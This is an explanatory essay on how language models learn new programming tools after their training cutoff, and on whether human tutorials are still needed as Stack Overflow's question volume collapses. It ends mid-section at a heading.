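# Do language models still need people to write tutorials about new technology?

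## How a language model comes to know a new technology

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude now write a great deal of software. They learned to do so largely from manuals, tutorials, answers on public forums and the code of finished programs, which people had published for one another. But programming tools keep changing, and new ones keep appearing. Many programmers now take their questions to a model instead of a forum, and models write part of the web from which later models learn. People therefore disagree about how future models will learn tools that do not exist yet. To follow the dispute, readers need to know how a model gets facts about a tool.

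### Weights and context

When a language model answers without looking anything up, it relies on its weights, which are numbers set during training. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines* (Shankar, 2026) describes three stages of training that the large developers have converged on. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the internet. Developers then train it on more selective text in particular fields, and finally turn it into an assistant that can reason through problems and use tools.

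At each point in the pretraining text, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the piece of text that came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. The weights therefore store a function's name as a tendency to produce certain characters after certain others, rather than as an entry in a database.

The context is the text that a model receives when it is used, including the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents or files the model has opened. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for a model released in September 2026, gives a context limit of one million tokens (the pieces into which a model divides text), or roughly 555,000 words. Text in the context affects the answer immediately but does not change the model's weights.

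A model's weights become outdated because its developer has to stop collecting text in order to train, test and release it. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a help page for users, warns that models may lack information about anything after that date. The weights also contain nothing that marks a fact as out of date.

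### A function changes its name

Consider an invented library called Gridlark, a package of ready-made code for working with spreadsheets. Other programs use it through its API, the set of functions and rules it offers them. For years, the function that opens a spreadsheet was called `load_sheet`. On 1 July 2026, Gridlark's makers publish version 2, which renames the function `open_sheet` and drops the old name. A user with version 2 then asks a model with a cutoff in May 2026 for a program that adds up a column of sales figures. The model writes `load_sheet`, the name used in thousands of examples in its training data, and the program fails at that line.

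Models make similar errors with real software. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested coding agents, which are models that can read files, run programs and revise their work over many steps. It reports in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* that agents without knowledge of the functions new in Next.js 16 wrote incorrect code or fell back on older patterns. A model can also make the opposite error and suggest functions that don't exist in the older version a project uses. The model's knowledge therefore needs to match the installed version. A model that had learned only `open_sheet` would not help a programmer with Gridlark 1.

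Pretraining is the slowest of several ways a model can learn the new name. Gridlark's makers publish release notes, users update their programs, and some of this text enters the training data for a later model. Even then, the old name has usually appeared in more files. If the training data holds 10,000 files with `load_sheet` and 200 with `open_sheet`, a model that simply matched these frequencies would write the old name 98% of the time. Real models do better when the surrounding text shows which version is in use. How often a fact must appear before a model reliably produces it is a separate and serious question.

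A developer who does not want to wait can train a finished model further on new text, using the same next-piece prediction. This is called continued pretraining. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a small model trained this way as a comparison in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, their study of Cangjie, a programming language that Huawei released in June 2024. The model, which has 6.7 billion weights, had been trained on existing Cangjie text and then on hand-selected programming exercises. Shen and colleagues point to a cold-start problem with this method: a new language has few users, so there is little text to train on, and producing more is expensive. Continued pretraining also requires control of the weights, which the makers of the leading commercial models do not release. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory entry that draws on OpenAI's documentation, customers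 cannot fine-tune that model (train it further on their own data).

In retrieval, the model or a search program finds the relevant page of Gridlark's documentation and places it in the context, so the model can use the name `open_sheet` in its answer. The model's weights do not change. Some software makers now publish their documentation with this use in mind. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, for instance, links to a plain index of the company's developer documentation and explains how to get each page in Markdown, a simple text format that is easy for programs to process.

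Retrieval can fail because the model searches for the wrong terms. Shen and colleagues observe that a model has trouble finding the right ones when it does not know the language. For example, a search for the exact string `load_sheet` in the version 2 manual might return nothing. Shen and colleagues therefore gave their agent a search that compares meanings instead of letters, which could connect "load" with "open".

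Someone other than the user can also add information to the context. Anthropic places a standing text, the system prompt, at the start of conversations with its models. Willison (2026) quotes the one for Claude Opus 5, whose cutoff is May 2026. According to the quoted passage, Anthropic suspended access to two other models on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, and Claude knows of these events only from this notice. Gridlark's makers could do the same for their own users with a single line about the new name.

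The remaining route is execution feedback: error messages, test results and other output from running code. A coding agent runs its program and receives an error to the effect that Gridlark has no function called `load_sheet`. It can then list the functions that the installed package does contain, or open the package's source code, find `open_sheet`, correct the line and run the program again. Shen and colleagues describe the process formally. At step *t* the model chooses its next action on the basis of a state

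sₜ = (Q, (a₀, o₀), (a₁, o₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)),

where Q is the task, each *a* is an action such as a search or a test run, and each *o* is the result that came back. Each step adds a pair to this history, and the whole of it sits in the context. With the official documentation and a means of running code, but no forum posts or tutorials, one of the models they tested went from solving 3% of the code-writing tasks in Cangjie to solving 63%.

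Running the code reveals only the problems that make it fail. If Gridlark's makers had kept the name `load_sheet` but changed the function to skip hidden rows, the sales program would have run without error and produced a wrong total. The agent would need a test with a known correct answer, or the release notes, to catch that.

What an agent learns through retrieval or execution feedback also disappears with the context when the session ends, so the next session starts again from `load_sheet`. A common remedy is to write the lesson into a file that the agent loads every time. Vercel used AGENTS.md, a file in the project folder that enters the context at every turn.

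### How far behind current models are

The developers of most leading models publish a knowledge cutoff, so the delay between the end of the training data and the release is easy to work out.

| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
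| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months |

Both dates for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, and the model directory LLM Reference gives its announcement date. The release date of Fable 5.2 is the date of Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and its cutoff comes from TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Both dates for GPT-6.2 Astra come from TrustList. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026 and, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, does not state a cutoff for it.

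Version 2 of Gridlark was published on 1 July, after the cutoffs of all four models but before their releases, so each model would have been out of date about it on the day it came out. A newer model also doesn't necessarily have newer knowledge. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 with the same stated cutoff, so a user who switched got a more capable model that was no better informed about software released over the summer.

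The gap also grows after release, because people keep using a model for a year or more. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic still listed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model with a cutoff of February 2025, a year and a half earlier. Anthropic has committed to keeping Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, when its training data will be more than sixteen months old.

A model's knowledge tapers off rather than ending at a single date. Anthropic defines a model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive and reliable, and distinguishes this from the date on which its training data ends. The two dates are the same for Fable 5.1 but five months apart for Haiku 4.5, whose training data ends in July 2025, according to Anthropic. Such differences probably arise because people continue to write about a new tool long after it appears. If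 Gridlark's makers had renamed their function two weeks before a cutoff, the training data might have contained very little about the change beyond the release notes.

### What each kind of technical text contributes

Shen and colleagues sort the resources for learning a programming language into official documentation, the environment that runs the code, and third-party material (public code, forums and tutorials). Judging whether people still need to write tutorials requires dividing the third-party material further, because its parts typically teach different things.

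A tool's documentation, the official reference and guides from its makers, describes what each function does. Gridlark's reference would list `open_sheet` with the inputs it accepts and the kind of result it returns, and the release notes would record that the function was renamed. The makers can publish all of this on the day of release. A reference is less helpful to someone who does not know which of Gridlark's sixty functions their task requires.

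In a tutorial, a user or teacher does that by leading the reader through a task. A tutorial on Gridlark might start with twelve monthly sales files and end with a chart for the year. It would show how the parts fit together, explaining, for example, that the dates need a common format before the files can be joined, and why it is better to remove duplicates after the join than before. Tutorials and documentation overlap, since many makers publish their own introductory guides. Vercel's index of Next.js documentation for coding agents, for example, includes a "getting started" section as well as the reference pages.

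Question-and-answer posts usually start with a problem. A user pastes in the error about `load_sheet` and says the program worked yesterday. Someone replies that another package has since installed Gridlark 2, and gives the command that restores version 1. Gridlark's makers could hardly have foreseen that combination. These posts pair the exact wording of an error with its cause and fix, but people write them only after running into trouble with a tool, so a brand-new tool has none.

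The library's source code shows how `open_sheet` behaves, even where the manual is wrong. Other people's programs show which functions and settings they choose in practice, but the code seldom gives their reasons. It also becomes outdated, since programs that nobody maintains will contain the old `load_sheet` for as long as they stay online.

A new tool starts with only its documentation and source code, and third-party text accumulates as people use it. Shen and colleagues consider the amount and variety of that text the largest difference between a new programming language and an established one.

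### Staleness and model collapse

Public debate about AI and the decline of human writing often treats two separate worries as one. One of them is staleness, which means that a model lacks facts about a new tool. The model that writes `load_sheet` in August 2026 is stale about Gridlark. Nothing else is wrong with it, and one correct page in the context is enough to correct its answer.

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can occur when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It can happen even when the technology stays the same. Suppose Gridlark never changes again, and each new model learns the library only from tutorials that the previous model wrote. Most of those tutorials open a spreadsheet in the ordinary way, but a few use the option for files with a password. By chance, one generation of tutorials may leave that option out, and then no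 later model in the chain can learn it. Whether anything like this happens in practice depends a good deal on whether developers discard the older text at each round or keep it and add to it.

A model's knowledge would go out of date even if people had written every page on the web. A model with a training cutoff in May would still not know a function name introduced in July.

Staleness and collapse are easy to confuse because text written by models can also spread outdated facts. Suppose the stale model writes a tutorial on Gridlark 2 with the old function name, a website publishes it, and a developer includes the page in the training data for the next model. One model's output has then made another model worse, as happens in collapse, but the damage is a single wrong name, which Gridlark's manual corrects. In collapse, a model's range of knowledge and expression narrows over many generations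 of training, and the manual could not restore it.

Staleness and collapse need different remedies. Access to current documentation addresses staleness but does nothing about collapse. A large archive of human writing from before 2022 offers some protection against collapse but doesn't cover Gridlark 2. A new tutorial written by a person could help with both problems, since it contains recent information and wasn't produced by a model.

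## Three answers to whether human tutorials are still needed

People give three main answers to how future models will learn new tools. Some say programmers must keep explaining new technology to one another in public. Many working programmers and software makers say an agent needs only the documentation, the source code and a way to run programs. Some researchers who work on synthetic data (training text written by a model) expect models to produce the missing lessons themselves.

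### People must keep explaining new tools in public

The programmer Peter Nixey, quoted in InfoWorld's *What comes after Stack Overflow?*, raised the worry by asking what happens when programmers stop pooling their knowledge with one another and give it straight to an AI system. Programmers did much of that pooling on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site. Suppose a user discovers that Gridlark 2 misreads dates when a certain other package is present. If she posts the problem and its fix, other users can read and correct the post, and AI developers can train on it. If she finds the fix in a conversation with a model, only she and the company that runs the model have a record of it. *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes the same move from public answers to private conversations. It also reports that the independent developer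 Pieter Levels asked in August 2026 what the next generation of models would train on.

Dan Klein, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and chief technology officer of an AI company, made a related point in May 2026 in Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*. Klein thinks models are smart because of what people put on the web without the models' help. He asked what would fuel them if people stopped creating "knowledge that is independent of these models". This independence matters because if a model misunderstands how Gridlark removes duplicates and writes fifty tutorials, all fifty will probably contain the same mistake. A user who has checked the totals against her own accounts adds information the model did not have. Klein's warning applies only if people stop creating such knowledge, and the Axios article reports that the share of new web articles written mainly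 by AI has stopped growing.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, turn a similar concern into an economic model. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Each is worth more in combination with the other. A person who makes the effort to learn finds out something about her own case and, as a by-product, adds a little to the community's general knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a critical appraisal of the model, gives the example of a physician who works through a difficult diagnosis, helping one patient and adding slightly to medical knowledge.

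AI can interrupt this process. Accurate advice gives people the answer for their own case, so they make less effort to learn and add less to the common stock, which deteriorates. The AI draws on the same stock, so its advice eventually gets worse too. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can vanish altogether, which they call "knowledge collapse", if people cut their effort sharply when AI helps them and the AI's advice is more accurate than a certain threshold. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run. Knowledge collapse is distinct from model collapse because it concerns what people know. Better pooling of human knowledge always makes people better off in the model and protects against knowledge collapse, which gives Nixey's concern some formal support. These results come from the model's assumptions rather than from measurements.

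Stack Overflow itself makes a similar argument. On 29 October 2026 its senior vice president of community published *The reports of Stack Overflow's death are greatly exaggerated*, which Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes at length. According to the post, "human-validated content" from the site helps to train models and supplies retrieval systems. A programmer may now see an answer inside a code editor, but someone first had to share it. The post concedes that 64% of respondents to the company's annual survey visit the site less often for simple questions, but says developers also report asking more advanced questions and using the site to check answers from AI. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Respondents are probably more attached to the site than most programmers are.

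The company also has a commercial reason to make this argument, whether or not it is correct. It sells licences to its archive, which it advertises to AI developers as a way to improve "performance and trust", and it sells businesses a system for collecting their employees' knowledge. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) counts only 969 new questions in September 2026, so the existing answers are a large part of what the company has to offer.

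The case for human explanation has four premises:

1. Using a tool well takes knowledge that its makers did not put in the documentation, such as which method suits which task and how the tool fails in combination with others.
2. People gain this knowledge through use, and models get it mainly from what people publish.
3. AI assistants weaken people's reasons to publish.
4. Models cannot fill the gap with their own writing, because it contains only what they already knew.

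It follows that future models will handle new tools badly unless people keep publishing explanations of them.

### Documentation, source code and running programs are enough

In early 2025 the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz, in *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, also asked where models would get programming questions and answers in future. He saw no clear answer, but suggested that models might make up for the loss by trying various solutions and checking which ones worked. Over the following year several experienced programmers reported that coding agents were doing much the same.

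The programmer Simon Willison (2025) argued that most programming languages resemble existing ones, so a newcomer needs only a few details, such as how the language writes loops and functions and how it manages memory. For many languages, these details and some examples fit into a few thousand tokens, less than 1% of the text that a current leading model can take in at once. Willison advised the makers of a new language to publish such a summary and let agents work in a loop with the compiler, the program that translates code into a runnable form and rejects code that breaks the language's rules.

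Willison (2026) tried this in January with a brand-new language. The model's first program did not compile. Willison then gave a coding agent the failed program and a copy of the language's whole project. The agent read the compiler's errors, searched the project's folder of examples and produced a working program. It needed the project's examples, but not a forum or a user's tutorial.

By March, Willison (2026) was making a broader claim in *Perhaps not Boring Technology after all*, reporting excellent results from coding agents with several tools that were too new for any training data. The prompt told the agent to run each tool's help command and read the output. Agents also coped with companies' private libraries by studying how existing code used them and then testing their own attempts. Many programmers had worried that AI would push everyone towards old, well-documented tools, and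 Willison had expected coding agents to do this most of all. These results are one programmer's experience, partly with tools that Willison had built, and they concern tools that a person has told the agent to use. Willison treats which tools a model recommends as a separate question.

Shen and colleagues, who tested agents on the new language Cangjie, describe official documentation and a means of running code as the "minimal viable set" of resources. They left out tutorials so that their method would work for a language that has no community yet. They treat the compiler as the final test of whether code is valid. Their agents' large gains on programming exercises suggest that these resources can help a great deal even without tutorials.

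The argument can be put as follows:

1. Most new tools resemble older ones, so a capable model lacks only a limited set of facts about them.
2. The makers' documentation and source code contain those facts, and an agent can read them at the time of use.
3. When the agent runs its program, errors and test results expose most of what it has misunderstood.

An agent can therefore use a new tool well before any user has written about it.

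Defenders of this answer accept that someone must still write accurate documentation, and that a manual for people may not be enough. Liu (2026), in *Building Next.js for an agentic future*, describes a year of work to make the web framework Next.js usable by agents. Programmers would see an error in the browser and tell an agent to fix it. The agent would request the page's HTML, the text that describes the page to a browser, and find nothing wrong, because the error existed only inside the browser. The Next.js team had to build ways to pass such errors to the agent. It also wrote a compressed index of the documentation and a set of "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and worked examples, that an agent opens when a task needs them. Willison lists three other software projects, Remotion, Supabase and Prisma, that have published official skills.

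A skill that leads an agent through an upgrade step by step is very close to a tutorial. So in practice, under this view, a tool's makers would write the tutorials instead of volunteers, and would write them for agents rather than people. A company like Vercel can pay for that work, but the makers of a small free library like Gridlark might not have the time.

In *A Language For Agents*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) also concedes that an agent does dramatically better with a language that is in its weights ("Obviously yes"). Zig, which changes quickly and seemed scarce in the training data, was "passable" but "not great" when Ronacher pointed the agent at the right documentation. Yet agents also struggled with Swift, which they knew well, because the software for building Apple applications is awkward to operate. Good tools can thus matter as much as a large body of writing. By August,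 Ronacher was bolder, writing in *Fast and Hard Code* (2026) that becoming familiar with a language "no longer matters". That remark is mainly about programmers, who can now have an agent write in a language they have never learned.

### Models can write the lessons

A model that can read Gridlark's source code can also write about it. It could explain `open_sheet`, invent exercises, run the answers and discard those that fail. An agent could consult these lessons when it uses Gridlark, or a developer could train the next model on them.

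*Grounded Skill Synthesis from Code at Scale for Agentic Intelligence* (2026) tests the version in which agents consult the lessons. A system derived a large collection of skills from existing code before any agent had seen the test tasks. In the tests, a model wrote an answer, then retrieved relevant skills and used them to review it. A control run used the same review step without the skills. The skills improved the result in 57 of 72 comparisons, and average scores rose by 2.3 to 7.4 points for every model and setting. Results improved in all nine comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in established software projects.

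The control runs also included a review, so the gain came from the skills and not just from a second look. The tests are weaker evidence about new tools, because they covered established software, competition mathematics and science questions, where models already have plenty of training data. The skills also came from existing code, and a new tool has little code besides its own.

Defenders of machine-written lessons must also address model collapse. If training on model output always damaged a model, developers could not use these lessons for training. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that researchers use the term for several different kinds of harm, so they can disagree about whether the same results show collapse. It asks researchers studying the harms of synthetic data to specify which kind they mean, so that developers can work out what causes each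 one and how to prevent it.

A lesson on Gridlark's current source code also differs from the chain of copies that people usually mean when they warn of collapse. The model wrote the sentences, but the facts came from the library, and the computer checked the examples. This partly answers Klein, because some of the information in the lesson comes from outside the models even though the text does not.

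Stack Overflow has also begun to support this approach. On 29 October it announced a trial version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where agents share what they have learned and verify one another's solutions. According to the PHP Architect podcast episode *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*, agents use "Today I Learned" posts and blueprints on the service more than questions and answers. An agent that spent an hour on the clash between Gridlark and another package could post a note about it for other agents, though the note might not be reliable. Machine-written lessons could then include knowledge gained from use, which defenders of human explanation regard as people's contribution.

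The premises of this position are:

1. Source code, documentation and the experience of agents contain new information about a tool.
2. A model can turn that information into explanations, exercises and worked examples.
3. A verifier, such as a test suite, can reject most of the faulty ones.
4. Training on the rest does harm only under conditions that developers can avoid.

Models can therefore supply the lessons that users have written until now.

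### Replies to each position

Critics of the human-explanation argument mostly dispute the premise that people will stop contributing. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* stresses that knowledge collapses in the economists' model only if people cut their effort sharply. Professional norms, curiosity and job duties could keep them working things out for themselves. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats each generation as a group of identical people and does not let generations overlap. Drawing on evolutionary anthropology, Robbins argues that including the missing generation would change the model's main results on stability. In software, this would mean that experienced programmers keep passing on what they know even after beginners stop asking in public.

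Defenders of documentation argue that many forum posts only repeated the manual. People asked because the manual was long and hard to search, but an agent can search it in seconds. This argument does not cover the clash between Gridlark 2 and another package, which neither manual mentions. The agent has to find the cause by experiment, and unless someone publishes the result, the next agent has to find it again.

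The best evidence for written expertise comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 87 realistic tasks in eight fields, each graded automatically. Agents attempted every task both without skills and with skills that experts had selected. The skills had to teach a class of problems and could not contain the answer to the task. With skills, the average success rate across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. The agents could already run programs and see the results, so the skills helped them beyond what execution feedback alone had provided.

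In software engineering, however, the gain was 11.6 points, compared with 28.8 in natural science. Li and colleagues observe that skills help least in fields that training data and existing tools cover well. Defenders of documentation can cite the smaller gain as a sign that agents need little help with software, but defenders of human explanation can reply that new tools are by definition missing from the training data. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), a separate study of software tasks, supports part of each answer. It found that a skill helped when it supplied a procedure the agent lacked, but could hinder the agent when its templates conflicted with the task's instructions. Neither study compared a tutorial with a good manual, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

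Li and colleagues also tested lessons that agents wrote for themselves. On three combinations, the agent first wrote its own skills and then attempted the task with only those. Success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while the experts' skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points on the same combinations. The drop is only partly evidence against models writing the lessons, because just one of the three causes the researchers identified, confident errors in the skills, concerns the quality of the teaching. In other cases the agent never found the skills it had written, or writing them used up effort it needed for the task.

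*SkillGenBench* (2026) nevertheless concludes from such results that models have difficulty extracting reliable procedures from raw code and documents. Defenders of machine-written lessons can point to the gains from skills that a system prepared in advance from a large body of code. The two sets of results are compatible if models write better lessons when they have a source and time to prepare. Both concern skills placed in a model's context, so they do not show what would happen if a developer trained a model on the same text.

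On training, those who take collapse seriously have replied to the argument about definitions. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports an experiment in which the variety of the final model's output vanishes with probability one. It argues that this is the result that matters in practice, because a developer trains a single chain of models and cannot average over many. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) warns that collapse threatens developers who use artificial data deliberately, as well as those who collect it from the web by accident. A test suite offers little protection against collapse, because it can reject a Gridlark lesson whose code fails but cannot detect that no lesson mentions password-protected files.

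Defenders of documentation can also object to machine-written lessons on the grounds that, if the manual is good enough for a model to write a correct tutorial from it, an agent could read the manual directly and avoid any errors the tutorial introduced. The reply depends on Ronacher's concession about weights. An agent that relies on the manual has to read it again in every session, and does less well than one that already knows the tool. A developer would need to train a model on the lessons only once.

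### Questions that would decide between them

- Are people publishing less about new technology, or publishing it elsewhere? A fall in tutorials and detailed answers across the web would strengthen the case for human explanation. If mainly simple, repetitive questions have disappeared, the loss is small and the other two positions gain.

- Does an agent with good documentation and a way to run code do better when it also has a tutorial? If it doesn't, documentation suffices. A lasting gap on large, realistic tasks would show that explanation adds something, though not that a person has to write it.

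- Who finds the faults that no manual mentions? If agents can find them quickly by experiment, documentation and execution feedback are enough. Repeated failure until a person publishes the fix would favour human explanation, and success with notes from other agents would favour machine-written lessons.

- Does knowledge of a new tool need to be in the weights? If agents work equally well from the context, developers can wait for the next model and rely on documentation meanwhile. A large remaining advantage for knowledge in the weights would make new training text valuable, whoever writes it.

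- Can a model write an accurate lesson about a tool it has never seen? If other models learn from such lessons as well as they do from an expert's, models can teach themselves. If errors survive the tests, people must at least check the lessons.

- Does training on checked, model-written text reduce a model's quality or variety when developers keep the older human text? A finding of little or no harm would favour machine-written lessons. Steady losses even under those conditions would favour fresh human writing, or keeping new facts in documentation and out of the weights.

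- Will a model choose a new tool when nobody has told it to? If it does so after reading the documentation, public writing matters less. If it keeps choosing the tools that were common in its training data, a new tool needs people or models to write about it widely, however good its manual is.

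## Is the supply of human technical writing shrinking?

Stack Overflow lets anyone query a copy of its database, so programmers' public questions are easier to count than any other kind of technical writing. KIberblick took these figures from the copy dated 24 October 2026.

| Month | New questions |
| :--- | ---: |
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT | 109,120 |
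| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

At the rate of March 2014, the site would have received September's questions in about three and a half hours.

The database leaves out deleted questions. Moderators and users have had longer to delete old posts than new ones, so the true peak was probably higher and the fall steeper. Counts for the same month also differ between copies of the database. For December 2025, PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, used an August copy that had 3,314 questions, while Futurism's *Stack Underflow* gave 3,607. Between August and October, the count for June 2026 rose from 1,076 to 1,705, while July's fell from 1,442 to 1,175. Deletion can explain July's fall, but not June's rise unless moderators restored posts. Counts for recent months are therefore approximate, though these errors are tiny compared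 with a fall of more than 99%.

Stack Overflow's decline began long before ChatGPT, and the number of new questions per month had almost halved by the time ChatGPT appeared. Annual totals in PPC Land's data peaked at 2.18 million in 2016, then fell to 1.34 million in 2022, 789,000 in 2023 and 109,000 in 2025. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) describes low user retention and falling contributions as long-standing problems that ChatGPT made worse. Many programmers blame the site's strict moderation. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* adds that moderators went on strike in 2023 and that the site's policy on AI content changed, so AI can't explain everything that happened after 2022.

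### How much of the fall came from ChatGPT

To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two of them serve programmers in Russian and Chinese, and OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two cover university-level and research mathematics, at which the free version of ChatGPT was then poor. The researchers counted weekly posts, meaning questions and answers together, from January 2022 to May 2023 and fitted this equation:

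log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β · Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ

Here Postsₚₜ is the number of posts on site *p* in week *t*. The term αₚ accounts for each site's usual size, and λₜ for anything that affected all the sites that week, such as a holiday. Treatedₚₜ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and εₚₜ is the remaining variation. The coefficient β measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the other sites once ChatGPT was available. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that all five sites would have followed similar paths without ChatGPT, as they had before its release.

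The estimate for β was −0.163, which means that posts were about 15% below the expected level on average over the six months (e^−0.163 ≈ 0.85). The gap widened as people adopted ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* found a similar drop for questions alone, which averaged 14.09% and grew to 27.88% by May 2023.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat 25% as a lower bound, because some users of the comparison sites must have turned to ChatGPT too. They did not extend the comparison to later months, when capable models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the four sites were no longer a good baseline for what would have happened without AI. The estimate covers only the beginning of the collapse. ChatGPT and its successors probably caused most of the later decline, given how suddenly it steepened,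 but no comparable estimate separates their effect from that of the site's other problems.

Burtch and colleagues found no sign of decline in Reddit's developer communities up to March 2023. They suggest that social ties between members protected these communities. Programmers who go to Stack Overflow only for a fix have little reason to return once a chatbot supplies it.

### Familiar questions went first

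The loss would matter little if the missing questions had only repeated old ones. Simin Li of Tulane University and Neha Sharma of the Wharton School checked whether they had, using about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. Users tag each question with the tools and topics involved. Li and Sharma counted a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before, which usually means that someone is combining tools in an undocumented way. The first question tagged with both Gridlark and a particular charting package would count. A beginner's question with an odd pair of tags would also count, so the method detects unusual subject matter better than difficulty.

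According to the research magazine Knowledge at Wharton, questions with familiar combinations of tags fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, or about 10,669 a month. Novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Li and Sharma call this pattern "selective substitution".

The share of novel questions rose after ChatGPT's release, but their number has since fallen. The percentages imply that users posted roughly 80,000 familiar and 43,000 novel questions a month before ChatGPT. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 had been novel, that would be about 98% fewer novel questions than before. Li and Sharma found the increase in share during the first months of ChatGPT, when models were much weaker at unfamiliar problems than they are now.

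*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) followed the site until November 2025 and measured the difficulty of questions directly. Four people graded a sample of questions as basic, intermediate or advanced. The researchers checked a language model against the 124 questions on which all four agreed, then had it grade 54,600 questions about Python. The share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%. Easy questions disappeared mostly from subjects the site already covered thoroughly. Across 30 programming languages, those with the most questions before ChatGPT tended to lose them fastest.

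The same caution applies to these shares. If Python's proportions held for the whole site, users posted about 16,000 advanced questions in November 2022 and about 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of about 86%. The number of easy questions fell by an even larger percentage, which is why the remaining questions look harder.

Because the votes on posts hardly changed, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had concluded that ChatGPT was displacing good posts as well as poor ones. Their result is compatible with the others, since votes measure how useful readers found a post, and a clear answer to a routine question can be very useful.

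### Experts answered less

A hard question is much more useful for training a future model if somebody answers it. Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland, followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months to see who stopped taking part. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports Ching's finding that high-reputation users left at an accelerating rate after generative AI became widely available in 2022. Less established users still tended to leave first, but their departures did not speed up in the same way, so the gap between the groups narrowed.

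Ching explains the departures by "signal compression". When anyone can produce an expert-looking answer with a chatbot, an answer that draws on years of experience no longer stands out, so experts have less reason to write one. This is plausible, but the timing of departures can't confirm it, because experts might also leave when there are fewer questions to answer or fewer people to see their answers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that the smaller audience is one reason experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions.

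Studies also disagree about whose posting fell most. Burtch and colleagues found the decline concentrated among newer users. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 8% among first-time users, about 22% among people with 1 to 100 earlier posts, and 15% among those with more than 100. They leave the disagreement for later research.

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) shows how the survival of questions that Li and Sharma found and the departure of experts that Ching found could both occur at once, though the findings seem to conflict. The researchers classified about 927,000 users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT. "Producers", only 2.2% of users, had made at least ten posts, at least 80% of them answers. "Consumers" had also made at least ten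 posts, but at least 80% of them were questions.

In the year after ChatGPT's release, the site's expert producers wrote significantly fewer answers. They asked about as many questions as before, and more of these concerned new or fast-growing topics. Consumers asked fewer questions and wrote more answers, but their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

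Question counts alone understate this loss for future models. A user who posts about the clash between Gridlark 2 and another package gives the next model a description of the problem, but the model also needs the cause and the fix. If someone pastes in a chatbot's guess in place of an expert's answer, the page adds little that the chatbot's developer didn't already have.

### Where the knowledge went

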